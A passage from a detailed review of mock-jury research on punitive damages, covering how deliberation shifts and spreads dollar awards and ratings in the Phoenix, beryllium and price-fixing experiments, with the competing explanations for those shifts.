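The researchers also wanted to know whether discussion made awards less erratic. They first repeated the Texas test of how well one set of verdicts predicts another, using deliberating juries' verdicts on the fifteen cases.

The typical correlation between two sets was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollar awards, so differences between the cases accounted for almost half of the variation in ratings but only about 6 percent of the variation in awards. One set's ratings predicted another set's dollar awards slightly better (a correlation of 0.33) than its dollar awards did.

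Because each jury gave both kinds of verdict, the researchers could also compare the awards of juries that had chosen the same rating. Ninety juries chose 4, the most common rating. The middle 80 percent of their awards ran from $200,000 to $5 million, and the largest was $100 million. Among the twelve juries that chose 8, the range was $1 million to $100 million.

The scale's upper limit could explain the spread among juries that chose 8, but not among those that chose 4, which could have gone four points higher. The juries that chose 4 may still have understood "substantial" differently, and they were judging different cases. Feigenson complained that the book describes each case in only a sentence, which makes it hard for readers to look for reasons in the facts.

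To find what deliberation itself contributed, which neither comparison shows, the researchers measured how widely awards spread around a predicted amount. When the predicted award is $2 million, the middle 80 percent of awards run from $690,000 to $8.22 million for statistical juries and from $300,000 to $15.48 million for deliberating juries. The top of the range is about 12 times the bottom for statistical juries and about 52 times for deliberating juries.

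The comparison has to use the same predicted award for both, because awards on an open-ended scale spread out more as they get larger. Otherwise the severity shift alone would make deliberating juries look more erratic. In the 1999 draft, Schkade and colleagues reported that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about $14.1 million for jury awards and $2.7 million for the medians of the same juries' members. Much of that gap arises because the jury awards were larger.

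The researchers recognised this and looked for the source of the extra spread. For each case, they compared the average award with the standard deviation, separately for individual jurors and for juries. Both sets of points lay on essentially the same line. They concluded that juries' awards were more spread out mainly because they were higher, and that deliberation itself added little random noise.

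This and the later finding that deliberating juries are more erratic than statistical ones at the same predicted award could both be true. The draft compared juries with single jurors, while the later test compared them with medians of six jurors. A median of six should be much steadier than one juror's figure, because unusually high and low figures tend to cancel out. A deliberating jury could therefore be more erratic than a statistical jury without being more erratic than one juror.

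### A jury compared with one juror

A rough calculation, not the researchers' own, can estimate where a deliberating jury falls between those two. It assumes that awards are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so an award of twice the typical amount is as likely as one of half that amount.

The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are about 2.56 standard deviations apart. For deliberating juries, the 90th percentile is 51.6 times the 10th. The natural logarithm of 51.6 is 3.94, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.54 on the logarithmic scale. For statistical juries, the ratio is 11.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.97.

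The median of six random draws from a bell curve has a standard deviation about 0.46 times that of a single draw. If statistical juries have a standard deviation of 0.97, single jurors should have one of about 2.09. With a typical award of $2 million, the middle 80 percent of jurors would range from about $140,000 to $29 million. The top of that range is about 210 times the bottom, compared with 52 times for a deliberating jury.

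Averaging the judgments of *n* independent jurors on the logarithmic scale divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*. Reducing it from a single juror's 2.09 to the deliberating jury's 1.54 requires *n* to be about 1.8, so a deliberating jury of six is about as noisy as the average of two jurors. The median of six jurors who don't deliberate is about as noisy as the average of 4.7.

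In the draft's figures for single jurors, the 10th percentile was above zero in seven of the fifteen cases, so the top of the range can be divided by the bottom in those cases as a direct check.

| Case | Middle 80 percent of jurors | Top ÷ bottom | Middle 80 percent of juries | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molten sulphur container | $150,000 to $15 million | 100 | $1 million to $50 million | 50 |
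| Allergy pills | $50,000 to $10 million | 200 | $1 million to $50 million | 50 |
| Motorcycle brakes | $25,000 to $5 million | 200 | $200,000 to $10 million | 50 |
| Circus shooting | $1,000 to $5 million | 5,000 | $100,000 to $20 million | 200 |
| Wheelchair lift | $2,000 to $3 million | 1,500 | $250,000 to $5 million | 20 |
| Defective yacht | $25,000 to $5 million | 200 | $200,000 to $20 million | 100 |
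| Rape in a mall parking lot | $30,000 to $3.25 million | 108 | $200,000 to $4 million | 20 |

In relative terms, juries varied less than individual jurors in all seven cases. The median ratio was 200 for jurors and 50 for juries, close to the calculated 210 and 52. The calculation is approximate because a log-normal curve cannot include awards of zero, which many jurors gave in the milder cases, and because each case had at most a few dozen juries.

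On the logarithmic scale, differences between cases accounted for 31 percent of the variation in single jurors' awards and 54 percent of the variation in juries' awards. In dollars, the shares were 1 percent and 10 percent. By this measure too, a jury's award depended more on the case, and less on who judged it, than a single juror's did.

Schkade and colleagues nevertheless concluded that juries are more erratic than individuals, because they measured the range in dollars. In the allergy pills case, the range spans $49 million for juries and just under $10 million for jurors. Both descriptions are accurate. A company that has to set money aside for a possible award faces a wider range of losses from a jury. But the ratios are the better measure of whether discussion brings people closer to a shared figure, and they show that it does.

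Discussion does not use all the information that six jurors bring. The median of their private judgments is fairly steady, but the jury's verdict is much less so. Schkade and colleagues noted the slightly amusing implication that courts could make awards more predictable by forbidding jurors to deliberate and taking the mean of their figures. They did not pursue the idea because it was too foreign to legal tradition and awards would still be quite unpredictable.

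### No standard for the right amount

Schkade and colleagues wrote that they had no independent theory of what awards should be, so they could not rule out that the increase in awards reflected the benefits of discussion. They said the median verdict of 100 deliberating juries might be more accurate than the median judgment of 600 individuals, but that their evidence gave no positive support for this hopeful view.

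They contrasted this with criminal juries, where discussion tends to favour acquittal. Researchers can at least ask whether that tendency brings verdicts closer to the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. No similar standard exists for deciding whether a company should pay $1.5 million or $10 million for a failed sulphur container.

The researchers were firmer about predictability. They called greater unpredictability "unambiguously worse in itself" and used this to support giving judges or an administrative body the power to set punitive awards. But elsewhere in the same draft they accepted that variable awards, including some very high ones, might deter misconduct better than any realistic alternative. If so, some unpredictability could be worth accepting.

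Feigenson objected that the researchers' concern with consistency assumes that deterrence is the main purpose of punitive damages, since companies can weigh the cost of safety against the likely penalty only if they can predict the penalty. Juries also punish because they believe a wrongdoer deserves it, and he argued that the book neglects this purpose. But desert is also a reason to want consistent awards. If two companies behaved equally badly, it is hard to see why one should pay fifty times as much as the other because it drew a different jury.

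## Explanations of why discussion raised dollar awards

In the Phoenix experiment, discussion raised punishment ratings in serious cases and lowered them in mild ones, but it mostly raised dollar awards. An explanation has to cover both results. In their 1999 draft, Schkade and colleagues attributed both to group polarization. In the published article, they attributed the higher dollar awards to rhetorical asymmetry, a built-in advantage in discussion for jurors who want a higher award. Simpler causes are also possible, such as the rule that all jurors had to agree, or the way the researchers wrote the cases.

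### Two theories of group polarization

Psychologists have two main theories of why groups polarize, and experiments support both. According to persuasive-arguments theory, a person's view depends on how many arguments the person knows on each side and how convincing those arguments are. Members of a group that leans towards severity mostly know arguments for severity, but they don't all know the same ones until they talk.

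Suppose six jurors in a serious case know, between them, four reasons for a heavy penalty and two for a light one. Each juror starts with two of the first kind and one of the second, so each leans modestly towards severity. After the discussion, everyone knows all six reasons. The margin in favour of severity has grown from one reason to two, and the jurors choose a higher rating. If every juror had known all six reasons from the start, the discussion would not have changed their ratings. In a mild case, most of the reasons favour leniency, so the same process lowers the rating.

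The theory allows for exceptions. A member with a new and convincing argument for the unpopular side can move the group back towards it, and Schkade and colleagues cite evidence that this happens. On a factual question, such as the number of countries in Africa, a group may move towards the one or two members who know the answer, because they speak with confidence and can give reasons.

Social-comparison theory explains the shift by how people want to appear to themselves and to others. A juror who wants to be slightly tougher on corporate wrongdoing than the average person might guess that the others will choose 4, and so write 5. If the others also wrote 5, the juror has to move to 6 to remain tougher. In a mild case, the same juror might want to look slightly more fair-minded than average and move down. Conformity alone would not produce this pattern, because people who only wanted to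 fit in would settle near the middle of the group's views.

The theories differ on what should happen when people learn each other's positions but hear no reasons. Social comparison should still lead them to shift their positions, and Schkade and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist David Myers in which it did. They also mention a third possible explanation, that people become more confident when others agree with them and are then willing to take a more extreme position.

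### Polarization on a scale without a midpoint

Either theory can explain why ratings moved away from the middle of the scale, but dollar awards are harder to explain. Researchers usually study polarization on scales with a neutral midpoint, so they can tell in advance which way a group leans. Schkade and colleagues acknowledged that dollars have no such midpoint. A jury whose members privately favour about $75,000 could be leaning towards a heavy penalty or a light one.

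They replied that the group's psychological leaning is what counts, whether or not the scale has a midpoint. One could go further and treat zero as the neutral point. Any jury that had decided to award money would then be leaning upward, and polarization alone would raise awards in mild cases as well as serious ones. Robbennolt (2002) similarly writes in *Determining Punitive Damages* that once jurors have decided to punish, their discussion is likely to centre on high awards.

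But the rating scale also started at zero, for no punishment. Jurors who gave a rating of 2 had also decided on some punishment, yet discussion tended to lower their ratings. Perhaps people judge a case mild or severe by comparing it with the midpoint of a bounded scale, but have only zero to compare it with on an open-ended scale. This is plausible, but the Phoenix experiment did not test it.

The draft also pointed out that awards cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. This helps explain why discussion raised high awards so much more than it lowered low ones. It does not explain why 83 percent of non-zero awards were above the jury's median, because that figure measures only the direction of each shift, not its size.

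### Is it easier to argue for more?

The rhetorical asymmetry explanation holds that a juror who wants a higher award has the easier case to make, however serious the misconduct. That juror can argue that a wrongdoer should get the punishment it deserves. A juror who wants a lower award may have to warn against overdeterrence, which means punishing so heavily that companies give up useful activities as well as harmful ones. Robbennolt connects this asymmetry with evidence that most people think about punishment in terms of what wrongdoers deserve. In economic theory, a company that is likely to escape detection should pay more when it is caught, but punitive awards did not change significantly when Sunstein and colleagues varied the chance of detection.

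The facts of the Phoenix cases may also have helped raise the dollar awards. Every company made at least $100 million in annual profit, so a juror could dismiss a $1 million award as 1 percent of that or less. Jurors had no similar argument against a rating of 4 out of 8.

Sunstein and colleagues relied on a survey of 87 University of Chicago law students for direct support. They asked what arguments people could make for a higher or a lower award in a case that warranted punitive damages, and then which side would be harder to argue. Fifty-five percent said the lower award, 15 percent the higher one and 30 percent neither.

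This evidence is indirect. The students predicted how hard it would be to argue each side but did not try to persuade anyone, and they may not think of the same arguments as ordinary jurors. The advantage must also be weaker or absent when jurors argue about ratings if it is to explain why ratings fell in mild cases while awards did not, but the survey asked only about awards.

Jurors who want severity do not seem to have an advantage when a jury decides whether to punish at all, and in criminal trials discussion tends to favour leniency. Hastie, Schkade and Payne had 121 six-person mock juries decide only whether a company was liable for punitive damages. Juries that began evenly split were more likely to decide against punishment, perhaps because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. In Phoenix, evenly split juries were equally likely to go either way. Any advantage for severity must therefore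 begin after the jury has decided to award damages.

Discussion can also lower dollar awards. Shea Adams and Bourgeois (2006), in *Separating Compensatory and Punitive Damage Award Decisions by Trial Bifurcation*, had 59 groups of five to seven people deliberate about a defective-product case. When the injury was minor, deliberation reduced compensation. Compensation is supposed to depend on the injury, not blame, so this result is compatible with the idea that people arguing for harsher punishment have an advantage in discussion. But it shows that an open-ended dollar scale is not enough on its own to raise awards.

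### Jurors who keep low figures to themselves

Awards could also rise because jurors who favour low awards say less. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper (1992) studied mock juries that set compensation in a complex price-fixing case. Robbennolt reports that jurors who had privately favoured lower awards were significantly less likely to offer their figure for discussion. Forepersons tended to have favoured higher awards than other jurors, and they had disproportionate influence on the result.

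Suppose six jurors privately favour $100,000, $200,000, $500,000, $1 million, $2 million and $5 million. Their median is $750,000. If the two lowest don't share their figures, the median of the figures the group hears is $1.5 million. A juror who wants to be near the group's typical view, or slightly above it, will aim too high, even if nobody has made a good argument for a large award.

This would explain an upward shift in dollars, but not why jurors who want low awards stay quiet. They may expect to look callous towards an injured person, or they may care less about the amount than outraged jurors do. If they were equally quiet about low ratings, ratings should have risen in mild cases as well, but they fell. Hastie and colleagues found that forepersons had no more influence than other jurors, so the evidence on forepersons is also mixed. Both studies concerned different decisions from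 the one in Phoenix, where jurors had to choose an amount of punishment.

Diamond and Casper also found that deliberation made jurors see the defendant as more blameworthy, and that jurors who blamed the defendant more awarded more. Some of the increase in their study may therefore have come from jurors changing their minds about the conduct as well as the amount. This explanation fits the serious cases in Phoenix, where ratings and awards rose together, but not the mild ones.

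### Averaging and compromise

Sunstein and colleagues also considered whether juries move towards the mean of their members' figures. A few very large figures pull a mean above the median. In the jury that awarded $50 million, the members' private figures ran from $200,000 to $10 million, with a median of $2 million and a mean of $3.54 million. A group that averaged its figures would usually award more than its median, even if nobody had an advantage in the argument.

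Of the non-zero awards, 64 percent exceeded the mean of the jurors' individual figures. About half would have done so if juries had been aiming at the mean and missing it equally often in both directions. The mean also predicted awards poorly, explaining 4 percent of the variation in them, while the median explained 26 percent. One juror who writes an enormous figure raises the mean greatly but evidently has much less effect on the group's award. Robbennolt notes that James Davis and colleagues found a similar result for compensation, with a model using the median fitting the awards of six- and twelve-person mock juries better than one using the mean.

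Averaging could still account for some of the shift. Of the non-zero awards, 83 percent were above the median and 64 percent were above the mean, so at least 19 percent were above the median but no higher than the mean. In the jury that awarded $15 million, however, the mean was below the median, so averaging would have produced an award below the median.

Jurors in real cases have told interviewers that their punitive awards were compromises between people who wanted a lot and people who wanted a little. If a jury splits the difference between its highest and lowest figures, the result can be well above both the median and the mean. For the jury that awarded $50 million, this midpoint would be $5.1 million, and no compromise between the jurors' private figures could have produced the actual award. The midpoint also depends even more on the largest figure than the mean does, so it would probably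 predict awards no better.

### Unanimity and holdouts

When a verdict must be unanimous, jurors cannot ignore a holdout. Suppose five jurors would settle for about $500,000, and the sixth wants $20 million and will not accept less than $5 million. The five could outvote the sixth if five votes were enough, but if all six must agree, they may have to go up to $5 million or fail to reach a verdict. A holdout at the low end can lower the award by at most $500,000, to zero. On the bounded rating scale, a holdout's influence would be limited in both directions.

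This explanation has the advantage of predicting that dollar awards and ratings will behave differently. Schkade and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt it. About a fifth of juries awarded at least the highest amount any member had wanted, which is hard to explain as a compromise with a holdout. Earlier studies had also found that groups polarize about equally strongly whether or not they have to reach a decision. The researchers accepted that a different voting rule might change the results somewhat and suggested testing this.

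The reply to the holdout explanation is incomplete. Four-fifths of the juries awarded less than the highest amount any member wanted, and a holdout could have pulled up any of those awards. Some of the remaining fifth only matched that highest amount, which a holdout could also explain. The earlier studies were about polarization, in which groups move further in the direction they already lean, so they cannot settle why dollar awards rose in mild cases where ratings fell.

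Other results from Phoenix are stronger evidence against the holdout explanation. Juries whose members started with similar figures shifted just as much as the others, even though they had no outlier to bargain with. The mean of members' initial figures also predicted the jury's award poorly, which suggests that very extreme members had limited influence. Neither result rules out holdouts in particular juries, and people who privately start with similar figures can still become stubborn once they have stated them.

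In an earlier experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, Kaplan and Miller (1987) varied whether groups of students discussing a personal injury case had to decide unanimously or by majority. They compared compensatory damages with exemplary (punitive) damages. They treated compensation as an intellective issue, on which a group looks for the correct answer, and exemplary damages as a judgmental issue, on which it looks for the morally appropriate one.

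According to Robbennolt's account of Kaplan and Miller's study, six-person groups that had to be unanimous awarded more in punitive damages than individuals did, but there was no significant difference under majority rule. Groups and individuals did not differ in the compensatory damages they awarded. Kaplan and Miller suggested that extreme views are more common when people decide on punishment, and that a group finds these views harder to ignore when everyone has to agree.

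The study is the most direct evidence that the voting rule matters, but it used students and a single case, and a non-significant difference does not prove that majority groups had no shift. Around 2000, only twenty states required unanimity in all civil jury verdicts. If the severity shift depends on unanimity, juries in many of the other states would show less of it than the Phoenix juries did.

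Kaplan and Miller also analysed what the groups said. They distinguished informational influence, in which people share facts and arguments, from normative influence, in which people conform to others' preferences or to unstated norms about how to decide. Groups setting compensation relied more on informational influence, while those setting exemplary damages relied more on normative influence. The difference was larger when groups had to decide unanimously. Members were least satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when they had decided exemplary damages by majority vote.

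These findings suggest that social comparison, rather than persuasive arguments, is the main cause of shifts in punishment. They are less clearly evidence against rhetorical asymmetry, because a juror who says "This company deserves to pay" is making an argument and also telling other jurors what a decent person would want. Jurors who favour higher awards could therefore have an advantage through either persuasion or social comparison.

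A group's understanding of its purpose may also matter. In a later experiment, *Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making*, participants exchanged notes with four other group members, and the researchers had written the notes to exert either normative or informational influence. Normative notes worked better when the instructions stressed harmony and consideration for others, and informational notes worked better when the instructions stressed finding the best decision. A judge who tells jurors to reach agreement on a question with no correct answer may encourage them to rely on norms.

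### One-sided case materials

Vidmar looked for a cause in the cases, arguing that the information jurors received overwhelmingly favoured the plaintiff. He counted thirteen sentences in the researchers' published sample case, only two of which favoured the defence.

Biased materials would raise jurors' private figures as well as the group's award, so they do not necessarily produce a gap between the two. Discussion must have an effect of its own, and persuasive-arguments theory offers a possible explanation. If each juror remembers or appreciates only some of the facts, and nearly all the facts are bad for the company, discussion will mostly remind jurors of further reasons to punish it. Vidmar's objection would then concern the researchers' choice of which arguments to make available to jurors.

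The sample was the allergy pills case, one of the more serious of the fifteen. A fair summary of bad conduct will contain more facts against the company than for it. In other cases jurors had good reason to be lenient, and in three of those the median jury awarded nothing.

A better test comes from three cases in which discussion lowered punishment ratings but raised dollar awards: Crandall, Sanders (the baldness treatment case) and Windsor (the computer monitor case). If the facts and arguments had favoured the plaintiff, discussing them should have raised the ratings too. Because the same jurors used the same text for both judgments, imbalance alone cannot explain why only the dollar awards rose.

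The movements in these cases were small, and in Windsor the median juror and the median jury chose the same amount. Three mild cases out of fifteen show that imbalance is not the whole explanation, but they are too few to show exactly what the rest of it is.

The test does not rule out a narrower version of Vidmar's objection. The materials gave jurors reasons to think the company less blameworthy, which could lower both ratings and awards, but no reasons to think a particular sum too high. For example, nobody explained what a $5 million penalty would do to the company's employees, customers or safety budget. Neither lawyer named a sum, so the jurors did not hear a high figure from one side only. But they may still have found it easier to think of reasons for a large award than to work out for themselves when it became excessive. That would be rhetorical asymmetry, but it would result from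 what the researchers left out rather than from a permanent feature of arguments about punishment.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these explanations, researchers could take a case like the baldness treatment and randomly assign some groups to give ratings and others to set dollar awards. In some groups, members would see each other's private figures but not talk. In others, they would discuss their reasons without mentioning figures, and the rest would deliberate normally. Some groups would have to be unanimous, some would decide by majority and some would not have to decide. Everyone would record a private judgment again at the end.

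If social comparison causes the shift, seeing other jurors' figures should be enough to raise dollar awards. If the cause is that jurors arguing for higher awards have an advantage, awards should rise when people exchange reasons, even without figures, and arguments for a higher amount should be more convincing in discussions of dollars than arguments for a higher rating are in discussions of ratings. If holdouts cause the shift, it should shrink under majority rule, and private judgments should move less than group awards, because jurors would be giving way without changing their minds. Repeating the experiment with a stronger defence, one that proposes a figure and presents evidence about the effects of a penalty, would test the remaining part of Vidmar's objection.

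Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Kaplan and Miller varied the issue and the voting rule. *The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making* (Hulbert, Parks and colleagues, 1999) examined a social norm of favouring an individual who sues a corporation. It compared individuals, six-person mock juries that only discussed the case, and six-person mock juries that had to reach a decision. Juries that had to decide awarded more than individuals did. The norm affected members' opinions in the juries that only discussed the case, but not in those that had to decide.

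Discussion could therefore change minds without any pressure to agree, while groups that did have to agree awarded more even though the norm had not changed their members' opinions in the same way, so there may be more than one cause. The norm that Hulbert and colleagues studied is also a reason to vary the type of defendant. In every Phoenix case a person sued a company, so an apparent general preference for severity could be sympathy for the weaker party. Cases with an individual defendant would help distinguish the two.

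*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of the voting procedure. Participants chose between gambles under either majority or unanimity rule. Discussion and the voting procedure both made a difference on problems with a correct answer, but only the voting procedure did on matters of judgment. Choosing between gambles is very different from setting punitive damages, but the same method would work with a jury. Jurors could vote silently on successive figures until they agreed, and researchers could compare the result with that of a jury that talked.

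Ohtsubo, Miller and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of group decision rules on decisions involving continuous alternatives*, re-examined the unanimity rule and extreme decisions in mock civil juries. It is unclear whether anyone has run an experiment that measures both ratings and dollar awards while separately controlling the figures jurors hear, the reasons they hear and the voting rule.

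## Other mock-jury experiments on the size and spread of awards

The Phoenix juries watched a short summary of a case, heard no dollar figure from either lawyer and had half an hour to agree. A fuller trial might produce smaller or more consistent awards. Two papers describe an experiment in Chicago that used such a trial. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Landsman, Diamond and colleagues, 1998) examines what happens when a court leaves punitive damages to a separate stage. *Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages* (Diamond, Saks and Landsman, 1998) examines why awards vary. The drug company G.D. Searle funded the research.

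### A trial modelled on asbestos cases

The researchers recruited 1,042 adults eligible for jury service in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and offered each $100 for a day's work. They combined transcripts of several real asbestos trials into one script and hired professional actors to perform it. The script replaced asbestos with beryllium so that participants would not rely on what they had heard about asbestos lawsuits. Lawyers who handle such cases considered the resulting trial typical.

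In the video, which lasted about two and a half hours, a plasterer named Thomas Boyd blames his lung disease on a fireproofing spray used at the building sites where he worked. The manufacturer blames his smoking. In the weaker version of the case, Boyd was exposed to the spray at 10 percent of his sites, smoked two packs a day and kept smoking after he fell ill. In the stronger version, he was exposed to it at 30 percent of his sites, smoked four or five cigarettes a day and quit at the first sign of trouble. The argument for punishing the company was that it had known early on that the spray might be harmful and had suppressed the evidence. Some participants saw the evidence of this misconduct during the main trial, while others saw it only if they had already found the company liable and awarded compensation.

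After the video, everyone privately recorded a verdict. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to 120 six-member juries, while the other 322 did not deliberate. For compensation, they could compare each jury's decision with its members' earlier private ones, as in Phoenix. They could not do this for punitive damages, because deliberating jurors in the two-stage trials saw the evidence on punishment only after their jury had discussed the case and found the company liable. Landsman and colleagues analysed individual judgments about punishment only among people who never deliberated.

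Jurors had good evidence about Boyd's economic losses. A doctor testified that Boyd's medical bills had come to $18,500 so far and would run to about $4,000 a year. An economist estimated his lost wages at about $300,000 and his remaining life at about 16 years. No witness gave a dollar figure for his pain and suffering. A quarter of the jurors heard a request for $250,000 for pain and suffering, and the rest heard no figure.

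### Compensation before and after deliberation

The table covers the 24 juries that awarded compensation and the 97 members of those juries who had privately favoured it. For the trimmed figures, the researchers lowered the highest 3 percent of awards to the 97th percentile.

| | Jurors, all awards | Jurors, trimmed | Juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic losses: median | $340,000 | $343,000 | $382,500 |
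| Economic losses: mean | $1,919,637 | $374,431 | $412,491 |
| Economic losses: standard deviation | $5,196,578 | $312,802 | $320,077 |
| Pain and suffering: median | $100,000 | $100,000 | $162,500 |
| Pain and suffering: mean | $2,301,969 | $291,660 | $486,097 |
| Pain and suffering: standard deviation | $4,255,056 | $521,359 | $714,556 |

Whether deliberation raised awards depends on which average is used. The untrimmed means fell by more than three quarters, but this was because a few jurors had privately chosen enormous figures. The medians rose by about an eighth for economic losses and by more than half for pain and suffering, and the trimmed means rose by 10 percent and 67 percent respectively. These increases may be underestimates, because the jurors' private figures leave out those who had sided with the company, who also took part in the deliberation and might have favoured low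 awards.

The increase for economic losses may have been a correction. Medical bills of $18,500, 16 years of care at $4,000 a year and lost wages of $300,000 add up to $382,500, which is exactly the median jury's award. Some jurors may have overlooked part of the total before the group put it together, though with only 24 juries the match could be a coincidence. Awards for pain and suffering, which had no such total, rose much more.

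### How juries can award more and plaintiffs expect less

Michael Saks, who worked on both papers, read the results differently. In a 2004 email that Vidmar quotes, Saks wrote that the damages tables showed no apparent sign of the upward shift that Sunstein and colleagues described. He added that in single-stage trials, a jury could be expected to award less than an individual who had not deliberated.

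The expected award depends on both how often juries award anything and how much they award. After the video, 51 percent of jurors favoured Boyd, but the comparison of awards includes only 24 of the 120 juries. The other 96 evidently gave him nothing. Combining 24 awards of the reported size and spread with 96 zeros gives a standard deviation of about $552,000, close to the $557,504 that Diamond and colleagues report for all 120 juries.

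These figures give a rough estimate of Boyd's expected compensation before a decision. About 51 percent of jurors favoured him and awarded about $579,000 on average after trimming, so a randomly chosen juror would have given him about $295,000 on average. Juries that favoured him awarded about $899,000, but only a fifth of juries did, so a randomly chosen jury would have given him about $180,000 on average. Deliberation made Boyd much less likely to win, so Saks could be right that juries had lower expected awards, even though juries that awarded compensation gave more than their members had privately wanted.

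The Phoenix experiment could not have detected this effect, because its participants learned at the start that the company had to pay compensation. They could still refuse to punish it, but deliberation did not make evenly split juries more likely to refuse.

Saks's doubts about punitive awards are harder to assess. His email gives no dollar amounts, and the experiment could compare punitive verdicts only with the judgments of people outside the jury. In the two-stage trials, the juries that considered punishment were also unusual because they had already found for Boyd. The Phoenix comparison of each jury with its own members is stronger evidence on this point, though the trial was much less realistic.

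### How much deliberation reduced the spread

Vidmar also cites the beryllium trial as evidence that awards vary much less among juries than among individual jurors. For total compensation, the standard deviation was $7,188,976 among jurors and $950,524 among juries. These figures are correct, but the table shows that most of the difference comes from a few extreme awards by individual jurors. After trimming, the standard deviation was slightly higher among juries than among jurors for economic losses, and considerably higher for pain and suffering.

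The juries' larger awards account for some of that increase. As a percentage of the mean, the standard deviation fell from 84 to 78 for economic losses and from 179 to 147 for pain and suffering. Diamond and colleagues concluded that deliberation has some potential to reduce variation but leaves a lot of it unexplained. Deliberation did eliminate the extreme awards, which matters to a company that could otherwise face a juror who wants to award tens of millions for one man's illness.

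Averaging six independent judgments divides the standard deviation by about 2.4, which would have reduced the trimmed figures from 84 to about 34 percent of the mean for economic losses, and from 179 to about 73 percent for pain and suffering. The beryllium juries fell far short of this reduction, although 24 juries are too few for a precise comparison.

The Phoenix results look similar when measured in the same way, since a jury's award there varied about as much as the average of two jurors' awards. Vidmar's claim that juries are steadier than single jurors is therefore consistent with Sunstein and colleagues' finding that juries are more erratic than the medians of six jurors.

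The beryllium trial also gives some evidence about why awards vary. Before the video, participants answered questions about their background, their attitudes to business and lawsuits, and their ideas about money. Some answers helped predict whether a juror would find the company liable, but almost none predicted the size of the juror's award. The one consistent predictor of awards was the sum a juror thought would compensate a car-crash victim for injuries such as blindness or the loss of an arm. This fits the outrage model's idea that people convert harm to dollars at their own rates, although the relationship was weak.

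Hearing a requested sum reduced the highest awards. The median award for pain and suffering was $100,000 whether or not jurors had heard the request for $250,000. But 5 percent of those who heard no figure awarded more than $1 million, and nobody who heard the request did. With awards above $1 million counted as $1 million, the average was $149,345 with the request and $225,674 without it. The Phoenix jurors heard no request, which may have made enormous awards more likely.

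The amount a plaintiff requests can affect groups as well as individuals. Diamond and colleagues describe a study by James Zuehl in which 39 mock juries considered the same injury. When the plaintiff asked for $10,000, $75,000 or $150,000, the juries awarded an average of $18,000, $62,800 and $101,400, respectively.

### A price-fixing case with figures from both sides

Diamond and Casper's experiment helps show whether awards still rise when the defence offers its own estimate. Their jurors, adults called for jury service in Cook County, had to decide how much a price-fixing scheme had cost another company. Experts for the two sides gave competing estimates. Of the 70 six-person juries, 69 reached a verdict.

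The juries awarded $269,444 on average, 26 percent more than the mean of $213,440 that their members had privately favoured. The median member typically favoured less, about $190,000 in the juries for which the researchers report it, so the increase over the median was probably nearer 40 percent.

Group polarization cannot easily explain this increase. Diamond and Casper found 47 juries in which at least three members had started near one side's estimate, and three quarters of these juries leaned towards the defence. Polarization should therefore have lowered most of their awards. Instead, the defence-leaning juries were twice as likely to finish above their members' mean as at or below it. This is some of the best evidence outside Phoenix that discussion about money can favour higher awards whatever the group's initial leaning.

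The result also weakens Vidmar's argument that one-sided materials caused the shift in Phoenix. Deliberation still raised awards in the price-fixing case, even though jurors heard a lower figure from the defence and many preferred it. But the increase was much smaller than in the most serious Phoenix cases, so a defence figure may limit the shift without eliminating it.

### The median member as a predictor

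Diamond and Casper also tested how well jurors' private figures predicted their jury's award. The award's correlation was 0.62 with the median and 0.54 with the mean, but only 0.25 with the highest figure and 0.20 with the lowest. Its correlation with the first sum proposed in the discussion was also 0.20. Jurors with middling figures evidently had more influence on the award than those at the extremes.

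Juries' awards can correlate highly with their medians and still differ from them. If every jury awarded exactly twice its median, the correlation would be 1, even though every award would have shifted upward. The median can therefore be a good guide to which juries will award more than others, even when it poorly predicts the amounts.

The mean of the jurors' individual figures predicted awards nearly as well as the median in this experiment, whereas in Phoenix it was almost useless. This is probably because the experts' estimates discouraged jurors from writing down enormous sums, which kept the mean closer to the median. In the 60 deliberations that the researchers transcribed, however, only seven juries calculated an average of their members' figures, and only four of those adopted it.

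The analysis also helps explain why findings about forepersons differ between studies. In this experiment, a foreperson's private figure predicted the award better than another juror's did, but only if the foreperson had taken a statistics course. That training helped in assessing the experts' calculations, but it would give a foreperson no special authority on how severely to punish a company.

Awards also varied much less among the price-fixing juries than among their individual members. According to Diamond and colleagues, the standard deviation fell from 82 percent of the mean for jurors to 45 percent for juries, not far from the roughly 34 percent that averaging six independent judgments would give. So these juries made better use of their members' estimates than the beryllium or Phoenix juries did. They were also the only ones with competing expert estimates of the amount in dispute.

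The psychologist James Davis developed mathematical models of how a group combines its members' figures into one. *The effects of group size and procedural influence on consensual judgments* (Davis, Hulbert and colleagues, 1997) applied this approach to damage awards by mock civil juries. His median-based model fit better, which agrees with Diamond and Casper's correlations and is equally compatible with an upward shift.

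Groups do not always favour spending more. In *The committee charge, framing interpersonal agreement, and consensus models*, Davis, Zarnoth and colleagues (1997) varied the instructions that groups received before discussing funding for AIDS education. Groups told to concentrate on the task, or on relations between members, allocated less money on average. Brief instructions can therefore change the sum a group chooses, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the Phoenix shift as a fixed property of discussion.

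### Later experiments and the lack of a direct replication

As of December 2026, there is no well-known direct replication of the Phoenix experiment, although a little-noticed one may exist. A direct replication would use the same cases, have juries give both ratings and dollar awards, and compare each jury's verdict with its members' private judgments.

The closest later test is a 2006 experiment by Shea Adams and Bourgeois. Deliberation lowered compensation awards for a minor injury and raised them for a severe one, much as punishment ratings had moved in both directions in Phoenix. Separating the decisions on compensation and punishment made compensation vary less from jury to jury and reduced the number of extremely high awards.

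Earlier experiments mostly found increases in damage awards. Diamond and Casper name two studies in which awards rose, in addition to those of Hulbert and colleagues and of Kaplan and Miller. The upward shift therefore has independent support, but the fivefold increases in the most serious Phoenix cases do not.

### Why the shift was larger in Phoenix

The size of the increase seems to depend partly on how much guidance jurors had about the amount.

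| Decision | Guidance about the amount | Increase after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's economic losses | The plaintiff's experts gave figures | 10 percent (trimmed mean) |
| Losses from price-fixing | Experts on both sides gave figures | 26 percent (mean) |
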